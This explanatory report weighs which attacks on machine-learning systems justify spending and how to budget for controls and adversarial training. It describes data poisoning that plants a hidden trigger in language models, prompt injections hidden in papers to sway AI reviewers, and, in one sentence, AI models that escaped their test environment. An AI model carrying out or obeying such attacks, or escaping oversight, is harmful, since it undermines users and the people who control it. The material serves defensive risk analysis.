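| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
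| Poisoning | Unrealistic (near zero) | Unrealistic (near zero) | Impractical (near zero) |
| Extraction | Solvable (low) | Solvable (low) | Impractical (near zero) |
| Evasion | Realistic (low) | Realistic (medium) | Impractical (near zero) |

A "realistic" attack could plausibly succeed and do measurable harm, so a robust model would be an important defence. A "solvable" attack can happen, but existing tools deal with it without a robust model. An "unrealistic" attack is unlikely unless the company is negligent, and an "impractical" one requires so much information that it would cost the attacker too much.

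The ratings are Raff and colleagues' own judgement, not measurements, and they apply to an average company. The researchers say an attack they call impractical may be a real concern for a particular organisation. They single out governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products.

White-box evasion gets such a low rating because anyone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. An intruder in a hospital's network could alter a scan so that a model misses a tumour, but changing the patient's record would be simpler. Grey-box attackers, who have only partial knowledge, have fewer such alternatives, but their attacks also work less well. Raff and colleagues cite tests under realistic conditions in which grey-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

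They dismiss poisoning for three reasons: careful tests often found it ineffective, an attacker who had to change a lot of data could better use the effort elsewhere, and companies can protect their data cheaply. A company can digitally sign each training example and its label to detect any later change. It can also restore an older, clean copy of the data. They recommend differential privacy to protect against extraction of training data. They doubt that many attackers would bother to steal a model when they could build their own.

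Raff and colleagues tested this reasoning on eight cases, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and proposed a remedy for each.

| Case | What happened | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers found strings of text that made malware look harmless | A robust model |
| Face-recognition service | A badly configured server exposed its training data and code | Separate storage, less detailed answers, and a robust model |
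| Machine translation | Researchers copied a model for one pair of languages | None needed |
| Printed patch on a hat | Researchers hid a face from recognition software | Cropping the image, or a human check |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Outsiders built a copy of the filter and used it to get past the original | None needed, as other layers still worked |
| Chinese tax invoices | Criminals passed a face check with stolen photos and deepfakes | Fingerprints, registration in person, or cryptographic keys |
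| Web search | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results | None needed |
| Voice verification | Researchers played a sound that made a system accept the wrong speaker | Accepting only registered devices |

Only the tax fraud brought criminals a known profit, which was $77 million. They used deepfakes to imitate a live person in front of the camera, which fits the pattern Apruzzese and colleagues describe. Hardening the face-recognition model against tiny pixel changes might not have stopped them, but requiring a cryptographic key issued in person would have made the stolen photographs useless.

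Six of the other seven cases were research demonstrations or security flaws that outsiders reported. Raff and colleagues recommend a robust model in only two cases, the antivirus product and the leaked face-recognition data, where an attacker could get detailed knowledge of the model (white-box access). They conclude that robustness is most useful after a data theft or when a company ships its model to users, who can take it apart. An average company can avoid giving attackers white-box access by keeping its model on its own servers, but an antivirus company can't.

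The cases are weaker evidence about poisoning. Raff and colleagues looked for black-box poisoning cases and found none, but they had excluded attacks that people carried out without algorithms, such as the corruption of Microsoft's Tay. If real attackers prefer simple methods, that exclusion removes the cases most likely to exist. The spammers' campaign against Gmail's filter is another example of poisoning by outsiders. Raff and colleagues also classified the patch on the hat as poisoning, but it is evasion because it changes an input to a finished model.

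### Which verdicts survive later evidence

The grid was first published in 2023, and its rating of poisoning now looks outdated for language models. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet it needed no more poisoned documents. Those documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text, far below the 10–30% that earlier papers had assumed. An attacker who can publish web pages might be able to supply that many.

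In the experiment, a trigger phrase made the model write gibberish, which is fairly harmless. The result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a much larger model leak secrets, or that they would get past a developer's data filters. But it removes one reason for calling poisoning unrealistic, which is that attackers would have to change a lot of data. Digital signatures don't help much if a document was malicious before the developer collected it.

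The threat is still "unrealistic" for the forecaster, because the retailer trains only on its own records, but not for a developer that trains on public web pages. The email agent's owner has to trust the supplier on this point. A more immediate problem for the owner is that someone who can add a file to the shared documents can influence the agent when it reads the file, without any training.

Model copying has also turned out to be more attractive than the grid implies. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to train their own. If Anthropic's figures are right, the accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, so limits on individual accounts may not be enough. Copying answers can be a cheap part of building a model, which is one answer to Raff and colleagues'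 question of why anyone would steal a model rather than build one.

"Solvable" therefore describes the recovery of training data better than the copying of a leading model. Differential privacy protects individual records, but it isn't designed to stop a competitor from learning from millions of good answers. Most companies need not worry much about such copying, because few of their models are valuable enough for a competitor to send 16 million queries.

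The verdict on evasion is the best supported. Black-box and grey-box evasion remain realistic, and ID.me and the tax fraud show that people attempt it when there is money to gain. But a realistic threat is only one that deserves attention, and Raff and colleagues' own remedy for the tax fraud did not involve a robust model.

The grid has no row for prompt injection, which is a serious omission for anyone buying protection today because people already use this attack. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers on a preprint server contained hidden instructions, some in white text, that told AI reviewers to praise the paper. This kind of attack requires no gradients or knowledge of the model's weights, only a model that might follow the instructions. The report doesn't show how often the instructions worked. But attempts take so little effort that the retailer should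 plan for them from the day it connects its email agent to outside mail.

AI may weaken the remaining verdicts by making attacks easier to find. Raff and colleagues themselves asked how dangerous attacks would become if machines could discover vulnerabilities. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the literature leaves out the skilled people's time that attacks require. An attacker using AI with abilities like those of the OpenAI models that escaped their test environment would need less of that time. For example, an AI system could try thousands of variations on a phishing page unsupervised.

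That doesn't automatically make white-box evasion a priority. If AI makes it easier to break into a company and steal a model, it also makes it easier to steal the customer database or redirect a payment, and an intruder would still usually choose one of those. It is therefore still fair to call white-box evasion "impractical" against a company that keeps its model private and has something easier to steal. That description never fit companies that publish their weights or install their models on customers' machines, because attackers already have access to those models.

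## How can an organisation choose among controls on a limited budget?

After an organisation rules out the attacks that can't do it much harm, it usually still has more possible controls than it can pay for. It can compare them by estimating how much loss each would prevent in a year and subtracting the cost. This is fairly simple for one control but harder for several, because they often stop the same attacks and because attackers can change their methods in response.

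### Annual loss and return on investment

The annual loss expectancy (ALE) is the cost of one incident multiplied by the number of incidents expected in a year. Infosecurity Magazine's *An introduction to return on security investment* attributes this calculation to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Suppose the retailer with the email agent expects two successful prompt injections a year, each costing $250,000. Its ALE is $500,000. The retailer's figures here are all invented.

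The return on security investment, ROSI, compares the loss that a control prevents with its cost. FAIR Institute's *Measuring the Return on Cyber Risk Reduction* gives the usual formula:

$$\mathrm{ROSI} = \frac{\mathrm{ALE}\times M - C}{C}$$

M is the share of the loss that the control prevents, and C is the control's cost. A filter that costs $40,000 a year and stops 60% of the attacks prevents $300,000 of loss, so its return is 650%. C should include staff time and the harm from wrongly blocked emails as well as the supplier's bill.

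The FAIR Institute criticises this formula as easy to calculate but incomplete. One problem is that a ratio favours small purchases. A warning banner on outside emails that costs $1,000 and stops 2% of attacks has a return of 900%, which is higher than the filter's. But the banner's net benefit, the loss prevented minus the cost, is only $9,000, compared with $260,000 for the filter. If the retailer could buy only one, it should buy the filter, so net benefit is a better basis for choosing than the ratio.

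### How much to spend on one risk

A company can often spend more or less on the same kind of protection, for instance by paying for more testing. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how far it should go. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more, and S(z, v) the probability after it spends z dollars. L is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. The company's net benefit is

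$$[\,v - S(z,v)\,]\,L - z$$

Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar reduces the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. The company should then keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

$$-\frac{\partial S}{\partial z}\,L = 1$$

Take a company that is certain to face an attack and would lose $1 million in a breach. The breach probability is 0.6/(1 + z/100,000), so it starts at 60%, and the first $100,000 halves it. The condition becomes

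$$\frac{6}{(1+z/100{,}000)^2} = 1$$

which gives 1 + z/100,000 = √6, or about 2.45. The company should spend about $145,000.

| Spending | Breach probability | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 60% | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| $50,000 | 40% | $400,000 | $450,000 |
| $145,000 | 24% | $245,000 | $390,000 |
| $221,000 | 19% | $187,000 | $408,000 |
| $500,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $600,000 |

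The first dollar spent prevents $6 of expected loss. If a breach cost less than about $167,000, even the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss, so the company should spend nothing. Spending $500,000 makes the system much safer but leaves the company no better off than spending nothing.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of formulas for S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without protection. Here that limit is $221,000. A company that spent that much would be about $18,000 worse off than if it spent the best amount, so the limit is not a recommended budget. For formulas of the shape used here, the limit is 25% of the expected loss, or $150,000.

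Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, extended the 37% limit to every case in which the breach probability is "log-convex" in spending. This means that the percentage by which each extra dollar reduces the probability never rises. The proof is short. Let z* be the best amount to spend and R the expected loss that remains afterwards. At the optimum, one more dollar would reduce R by a dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of it. Since the percentage reduction never rises, every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. The loss before any spending, vL, must therefore have been at least R multiplied by e^(z*/R). Writing u for z*/R, this gives

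$$\frac{z^*}{vL} \;\le\; u\,e^{-u} \;\le\; \frac{1}{e}$$

because u e^(−u) is largest when u is 1.

Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable system isn't always the best place to spend money. In one of their two families of breach probability functions, highly vulnerable systems are extremely expensive to protect. With a potential loss of $400,000 and their example value for the effectiveness of spending, protecting a system is worthwhile only if its initial breach probability is between roughly 10% and 70%. Below that range there is little risk to remove, and above it spending reduces the risk too little to justify the expense. A company with a system above the range may do better to keep valuable data off it.

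### Where the 37% limit fails

The limit holds only if a company can buy protection a little at a time, and many controls are all-or-nothing. If a company can eliminate an expected loss of $600,000 only by paying $500,000, it should pay, even though that is 83% of the expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit might hold for every formula that met their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't. His counterexample is a threat that a company can remove entirely by spending an amount b:

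$$S(z,v) = v\,(1 - z/b)^k \quad \text{for } z < b$$

When k is just above 2, the best amount to spend can approach 50% of the expected loss. Willemson then adjusts the end of the curve so that the threat never quite disappears, which satisfies all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions without changing the result. If he also drops a technical condition about the curve's smoothness, k can be close to 1 and the best amount can approach 100%. At k = 1.1, it can reach 79%. When k is close to 1, each dollar is almost as useful as the one before, so a company that has reason to start spending should continue almost to the end of the curve.

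Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which involved spending that becomes more effective at first and then less effective. Monitoring can work like this, since alerts do little good until the company has hired someone to read them. Gordon and Loeb later acknowledged in *Investing in Cybersecurity* that the 37% rule can fail when Lelarge's assumptions don't hold.

The original model also leaves out catastrophic losses. It treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million, but a company that would go bankrupt if it lost $100 million has good reason to spend more to prevent it. The 37% figure is still useful as a check on a proposed budget. Anyone who wants to exceed it should be able to explain why it doesn't apply, for example because there is a large fixed cost or because the company couldn't survive the loss.

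### Choosing several controls

The company has to choose the best set of controls it can afford. In Lelarge's version of the problem, each control has a price and multiplies the breach probability by some factor, such as 0.4 for a control that stops 60% of attacks. The company looks for the affordable set whose factors have the smallest product. Ten controls can form 1,024 different sets, which a spreadsheet can check one by one. Forty controls can form over a trillion, so the company needs an optimisation program.

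Multiplying the factors assumes that the controls fail independently. Suppose the retailer can buy two filters, A and B, that each stop 60% of attacks. If they fail independently, B also stops 60% of the 40% that get past A, so together they stop 84%. If they stop the same attacks, B adds nothing to the 60% that A already stops. In the best case, B stops everything that A misses, and together they stop every attack.

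Controls for AI systems often don't fail independently. Two filters built on similar language models and trained on similar known attacks will probably miss many of the same new ones. A control that works differently is more likely to stop attacks that a filter misses. For example, the retailer could require an employee to approve any email from the agent to a new address. Employees might approve messages without reading them, but wording that confuses a filter doesn't directly cause that failure.

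Suppose the approval step costs $60,000 a year, including employees' time, and stops half of all attacks, independently of the filters. Each filter costs $40,000, and the retailer has $110,000 to spend, so it can't afford all three.

| Purchase | Cost | Attacks stopped | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter A | $40,000 | 60% | $300,000 | $260,000 |
| Filters A and B, if they stop the same attacks | $80,000 | 60% | $300,000 | $220,000 |
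| Filters A and B, if independent | $80,000 | 84% | $420,000 | $340,000 |
| Filter A and approval step | $100,000 | 80% | $400,000 | $300,000 |

Judged separately, each filter has a return of 650%, against 317% for the approval step, so a retailer that ranked controls this way would buy both filters. Adding up the filters' benefits, it would expect to prevent $600,000 of loss a year, which is more than the $500,000 it stands to lose. If the filters stopped the same attacks, the retailer would be worse off than with one filter, because it would pay for the second without preventing any more loss.

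The retailer can avoid this mistake by testing filter B only on attacks that got past filter A. If 40 of 100 test attacks get past filter A and filter B stops 10 of those, then adding filter B stops 10 more attacks, however many it would have stopped by itself.

### When attackers choose the route

The calculation above treats attacks as a fixed mixture, of which each control stops some share. But an attacker who finds one route blocked may try another. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, represent this with an attack graph, a map of the steps by which an intruder can reach a target. The probability that a route works is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the attacker takes the route with the highest probability:

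$$R(s) = \max_{\pi}\;\prod_{e\in\pi} p_e(s)$$

Here s is the set of controls, π is a route, e is a step on that route, and p is the probability that the step succeeds despite the controls. The defender chooses the affordable set with the smallest R.

Suppose a thief wants the retailer's supplier contracts and knows three ways to get them.

| Route | No controls | Outgoing email restricted | Remote images blocked too |
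| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent emails the contract out | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| The agent's summary loads an image from the thief's server | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| The thief logs in with a stolen password | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| The thief's best chance | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Restricting email almost closes the email route, but the thief's best chance falls only from 80% to 50%, because the thief can use remote images instead. Blocking remote images alone would achieve nothing, because the thief would use email. Once the retailer has restricted email, blocking images cuts the thief's best chance by 20 percentage points, to 30%. More spending on the agent is then useless against this thief until the retailer does something about stolen passwords. A control is worth less in a set than alone when it overlaps with other controls, but it can be worth more when attackers have alternative routes.

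This way of counting is pessimistic because it assumes the thief knows about every route and can use it. Many criminals try one method on thousands of targets and move on when it fails. Against them, blocking remote images helps even if email remains open. The retailer should use the worst route when planning for a determined attacker with a particular target, and the mixture when planning for opportunists.

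Malacaria and Zhang cite a method that usually finds the best set of controls in under four minutes, even for graphs with 20,000 points. Obtaining the probabilities is harder. They note that nobody can directly observe how effective each control is, so they call their solutions optimal only within the model, which also assumes that controls act independently. They mainly study whether language models can choose controls well. On small, explicit graphs, the language models often came close to the optimum, but they rated a poor set of controls much higher when it was relabelled "optimal". A company that asks a chatbot to compare security proposals should therefore remove suppliers' names and claims first.

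### Two models for AI systems

Gordon and Loeb take both the company's system and the threat as given. Two papers from 2026 each change one of these assumptions. Both papers derive their results from assumed formulas rather than from records of attacks.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, considers a company that chooses how widely to use AI as well as how much to spend on defending it. Wider use makes a breach both more likely and more harmful. Choi also assumes that companies give more capable systems more access to data and more authority to act, because their controls on access haven't caught up. If θ is the system's capability and λ the severity of a breach, the best spending on AI-specific defence for each unit of AI use is

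$$\frac{d^*}{\alpha} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \lambda\theta \le 1 \\ \sqrt{\lambda\theta}-1 & \text{if } \lambda\theta > 1 \end{cases}$$

where d is the spending and α the amount of use. The threshold exists because the first unit of defence costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by λθ. If λθ is 0.8, the company should buy no AI-specific defence and rely on its ordinary security. At 4, it should spend one unit of defence per unit of use, which halves the chance of a breach through the AI. At 9, it should spend two, which reduces the chance to a third.

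Choi's main result is that better AI can lead a company to use less of it. Suppose λ and the company's readiness to benefit from AI are both 2. As capability rises from 1 to 2, the best amount of use falls from 1.17 to 1.00, because the risk grows faster than the productivity gain. The best amount then rises to 1.34 when capability reaches 4. The fall does not occur if the company limits the damage from a breach enough to bring λ down to 1.

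This suggests that a company should consider restricting an agent's access before buying special monitoring for it. With less access to sensitive data, the agent might fall below the threshold at which monitoring is worth its cost. But the units are abstract, so a company can't look up its own λθ. The assumption that more capable systems get more access is also uncertain. Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, but acknowledges that such surveys don't show this. Where access doesn't rise with capability, the model predicts no fall in use.

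Attackers don't respond to the company's choices in Choi's model. In Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, they do. A Stackelberg model is a game in which one player commits first and the other reacts. The defender pays for testing, which finds weaknesses at a rate m, and for incident response, which repairs a successful attack at a rate μ. The attacker sees this and decides how much effort to put into finding a weakness first. An attack isn't worth any effort if

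$$m\,\mu \;\ge\; \frac{v\,r}{c_A}$$

In this model, v is the attacker's gain for each day the attack keeps working, r is the speed at which a unit of effort reveals weaknesses, and c is the cost of that unit.

For example, suppose an attacker gains $2,000 a day, and each $500 of effort raises their daily rate of finding a weakness by 0.01. The threshold is 0.04. If the defender takes an average of ten days to find a weakness and ten to repair a successful attack, both rates are 0.1 and their product is 0.01. The attacker does best by spending $5,000, for a 50% chance of success. If the defender cuts both times to five days, the product reaches 0.04 and the attacker gives up. Cutting the repair time alone to two and a half days would have the same effect.

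Deterrence may still cost more than it is worth. If repair still takes ten days and the defender loses $10,000 for each day of a successful attack, the best choice depends on the price of raising the testing rate by 0.1. At $25,000 or more, the defender should buy no extra testing. At $12,500 or less, it should buy enough to deter the attacker completely. Between those prices, it should buy some testing and accept that attacks will continue. At $20,000, for instance, the best plan leaves the attacker a 37.5% chance of success.

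Majumdar and Chavan assume that harm accumulates for as long as an attack works. This fits an attack that runs up computing bills on a stolen account, but not the theft of a contract, which the agent can send in a few seconds and no later repair can bring back. They also assume that the attacker knows how good the defences are and cares only about profit.

Different assumptions about how attackers respond lead to very different budgets. In the model in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), a defender who faces a rational attacker may have reason to spend up to the entire potential loss, and Gordon and Loeb's formula recommends too little for many levels of vulnerability. A company that expects attackers to adapt should therefore be cautious about applying the 37% limit.

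### When the inputs are guesses

One objection to all these calculations is that nobody knows the right inputs, so a precise answer based on guesses can seem more reliable than it is. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to determine the probability of an attack or of its success, and Willemson adds that there is no reason to think their formulas describe any real system.

However, a company doesn't need precise inputs if the same decision is good across their plausible range. In the example with the $1 million loss, suppose the initial breach probability could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

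| True initial breach probability | Best spending | Extra cost of spending $145,000 instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | $73,000 | $21,000 |
| 60% | $145,000 | none |
| 90% | $200,000 | $12,000 |

The best amount varies widely, but the company loses little by spending $145,000 in every case, so arguing at length about the true probability is pointless. An error about effectiveness is more serious. If halving the breach probability takes $1 million instead of $100,000, spending $145,000 prevents only $76,000 of loss, leaving the company $69,000 worse off.

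It helps to calculate the value at which the decision would change. Spending $145,000 breaks even if halving the breach probability would take about $455,000 of spending. The company then has to judge only whether the actual amount is above or below that, which is easier than estimating it exactly. The retailer should buy filter B if it stops more than 40% of the attacks that get past filter A, and the approval step if it stops less than 40%.

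If the plausible range includes the value at which the decision changes, the company should consider paying for better information. Suppose the retailer thinks the two filters are equally likely to be independent or to stop the same attacks. Buying both then has an average net benefit of $280,000, so the retailer would choose filter A and the approval step, which have a net benefit of $300,000. If a conclusive test first showed which possibility is true, the retailer would buy both filters half the time, for a net benefit of $340,000, and otherwise keep its original plan. The average would rise to $320,000, so the test is worth up to $20,000. It would be worth nothing if both possibilities led to the same choice. A test priced at $5,000 would be a good purchase and fits within the budget.

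Information of this kind is easier to get about controls than about attackers. A company can run test attacks against a filter this week, but it can't measure in advance how many criminals will attack next year. For threats that are rare and very costly, the range may remain too wide for the company to choose by calculation, so it has to decide how large a loss it is willing to risk.

### Legal minimums

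A company that counts only its own losses will tend to spend too little on security, because attacks on it can also harm others. For example, a hijacked email agent might send malicious messages to the retailer's suppliers. In Lelarge's model of a network, each participant's security also benefits the others, so participants invest less than would be best for the group.

Laws can correct some of this by requiring protection whether or not the company's own calculation favours it. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their security measures must address poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't prescribe particular techniques, so a provider can comply without adversarial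 training if other measures suit the risk.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them. The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A company now designing a system for one of these uses should budget for compliance, since the system will probably still be running when the duties begin.

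The retailer's email agent probably isn't a high-risk system. But if it handles personal data covered by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the retailer must provide security appropriate to the risk. The GDPR lets companies consider the cost of a measure, so cost-benefit estimates can help to justify a choice, as long as the retailer still provides the protection the law requires.

A company should therefore start with the cheapest set of controls that meets its legal duties and judge every other control by what it adds to that set. Suppose a rule required the retailer to have an employee approve emails to new addresses. The approval step would stop half of the attacks, so filter A would prevent $150,000 of loss a year instead of $300,000. The filter would still be worth buying at $40,000 but not at $200,000.

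## What does adversarial training cost?

With the usual 7 to 10 attack steps, adversarial training takes roughly 6 to 11 times as much computation as ordinary training of the same network on the same data. Newer single-step methods need well under half that. But developers of the most robust models use bigger networks and far more data, which can raise the computation to thousands of times that of a simple ordinary model. Nearly all robust models also make more mistakes on unattacked inputs. Most of these measurements come from image classifiers, and the figures for language models are different.

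### Counting the computation

For each batch of images, ordinary training runs one forward pass through the network to produce the answers and one backward pass to compute the gradient for updating the weights. Each PGD step adds another pair of passes, so Shafahi and colleagues count K + 1 pairs for K attack steps. Training with seven steps therefore takes about 8 times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with ten steps takes about 11 times as much.

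This count is slightly too high. An attack step needs the gradient only for the pixels, so it can skip the gradient for the weights, which is about a third of the work in a forward and backward pass. Skipping it, 7-step training would take about 6 times as much computation as ordinary training, and 10-step training about 8 times as much. Measured times fall between these estimates and the original count. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes for 7-step training, or 6.9 times as long. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the factor for 10 steps at 9 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

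Raff and colleagues give a much higher figure, writing that a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one. They cite Mądry and colleagues, whose seven attack steps on CIFAR-10 imply a factor of only about 8. The higher figure makes more sense as a comparison between a basic ordinary model and one of the most robust models anyone has trained. For example, WideResNet-28-10, a common CIFAR-10 network, might train on the dataset's 50,000 images 200 times. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model used a much larger network and far more images.

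| | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues' best model | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights in the network | 36 million | about 365 million | 10 |
| Images processed in training | 10 million | 500 million | 50 |
| Relative cost per image and weight | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Total computation | | | about 4,500 |

Only the factor of 9 comes from the attacks. The rest comes from a larger network and more data, which could also improve an ordinary model. Repeated training runs could explain part of the gap too. A developer who needs ten adversarial runs to find good settings pays about 110 times the price of one ordinary run, although ordinary models also need some tuning.

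If ordinary training costs $10,000, adversarial training would cost $110,000 at a factor of 11 and $10 million at a factor of 1,000. A company that wants to harden a model it already trains, using data it already has, should start its estimate from the factor of 11.

### "Free" adversarial training

Standard adversarial training computes the gradients for the image and for the weights in separate passes, but a single backward pass can produce both with little more computation than one requires. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues used this to develop "free" adversarial training, which is about as fast as ordinary training.

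This method uses each backward pass to update both the model's weights and the attack. One backward pass gives each image only one attack step, so the developer trains on the same batch several times in a row, which strengthens the attack with each repeat. To keep the total work constant, the developer goes through the dataset fewer times. The attack on each new batch starts from the pixel changes left over from the previous batch.

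| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 780 | 95.01% | 0.00% |
| Free, 2 repeats | 816 | 91.45% | 33.92% |
| Free, 8 repeats | 785 | 85.96% | 46.82% |
| Free, 10 repeats | 785 | 83.94% | 46.31% |
| Standard, 7 attack steps | 5,418 | 87.25% | 45.84% |

Free training with eight repeats was slightly more robust than the standard method and slightly less accurate on clean images. Shafahi and colleagues also used it to train a model on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, in two days on four GPUs. The model was 40% accurate under PGD. One earlier group had used 53 GPUs for adversarial training on ImageNet and another had used 128, though with a different form of attack.

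### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

A developer can also save time by using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes only one attack step, as large as the limit ε allows. Training this way takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training. The method is older than PGD training, but Mądry and colleagues found that it can leave a network with no resistance to PGD. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, credits Wong and colleagues with showing in 2020 that starting the single step from a random point can prevent this.

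Single-step training can still fail suddenly, even with a random start. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD falls to zero within a few passes through the data, while accuracy under the single-step attack rises quickly.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen at once. Suppose ε is 8 and the loss on the original image is 0.5. The loss rises to 2.0 if the attacker changes the pixels by 4, but falls to 0.3 at a change of 8. The single-step attack changes the pixels by 8 all at once and produces an image that the network handles well. PGD moves by 2 at a time and finds the harmful image at 4. A developer who trains with the single-step attack uses only the image at 8, so the network never learns to handle the one at 4.

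*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis, reports that before the collapse, a few training images appear whose loss falls when the attack should have raised it. Penalising these images prevented the collapse with almost no extra computation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a trigger in the image instead of to what the image shows. In this case, the trigger is the pattern left by the training attack. Researchers are still proposing other explanations, such as the one in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026).

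A developer who tests only with the training attack would think the model was improving. To catch the failure, they have to test with a multi-step attack during training and keep the version that does best.

### The best fast methods now

Researchers have since published many remedies for catastrophic overfitting, but often tested them on different networks with different data. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than 20 methods using the same small network for each dataset, the same training schedule and no extra data. They trained each model three times and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

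| Method | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 33 | 75.20% | 44.34% |
| Single-step with random start | 32 | 77.66% | 43.09% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 30 | 80.54% | 48.64% |
| LIET | 43 | 80.68% | 49.99% |
| FGSM-PGI | 44 | 79.72% | 49.89% |
| NuAT | 49 | 80.98% | 50.10% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 117 | 82.36% | 50.49% |

The four named methods all use a single attack step and add something to prevent the collapse. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradients saved earlier in training, for example, while NuAT penalises inconsistent outputs for slightly altered versions of the same image. Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training, added about a minute to PGD training and raised its robust accuracy from 44.33% to 50.49%. Pan and Yao used it for the fast methods too, so the last row is the fairest comparison.

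By this measure, free training and the plain random start are now out of date. The best single-step methods come within about half a percentage point of PGD training while taking 37% to 42% as long. Pan and Yao don't report a time for ordinary training, but single-step training without additions took 33 minutes, so ordinary training would probably take about half that. LIET would then take about 2.6 times as long as ordinary training, and PGD about 7 times as long.

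However, the ranking changes on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, NuAT's robust accuracy was 14.41%, against 26.90% for PGD with weight averaging. LIET reached 26.64%, but its clean accuracy was 50.47%, about 7 points below PGD's. FGSM-PGI's robust accuracy was 26.29%, and its clean accuracy was only 1 point below PGD's. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of larger images, FGSM-PGI also came close to PGD on both measures but needed 18.6 gigabytes of GPU memory instead of 4.6.

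Some methods' results also vary widely from one run to the next. ELLE averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Two runs at 47% and one at 3% would give about the same figures. A developer may therefore have to pay for several runs to get one good model. Pan and Yao helped to develop LIET, so it would be useful for others to repeat the comparison using the code they have published.

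### What more computation buys

Even the best of these small networks fails on about half of the attacked images. Two research groups have studied how much it would help to use larger networks and train them for longer.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 GPU hours. They varied the size of the network, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the data included a million synthetic images. They then took the best model at each level of computation and fitted a curve:

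$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times F^{\,0.01}$$

F is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and C is a constant. The exponent is so small that ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use and carbon emissions grow almost in proportion to computation, so they rise about ninefold for the same gain.

By this formula, going from 60% to 70% would take about 5 million times as much computation. That projection is very uncertain because it is very sensitive to the exponent. If the exponent were 0.015, which is also roughly 0.01, the factor would be about 30,000.

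The formula also describes only the training methods in the study. The best of the study's 320 models reached 60.14% accuracy, but another group had already published a model that reached 71%. The next year, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% with perhaps 20 to 30 times the computation of Debenedetti and colleagues' largest runs, rather than the hundreds of millions of times implied by the formula. One big difference was that Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images. Debenedetti and colleagues had also noticed that accuracy rose faster with computation when they added synthetic data.

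Bartoldson and colleagues took data into account from the start. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. With ideal synthetic images, one of their formulas for the loss is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither changes E, which is larger when the images are less realistic.

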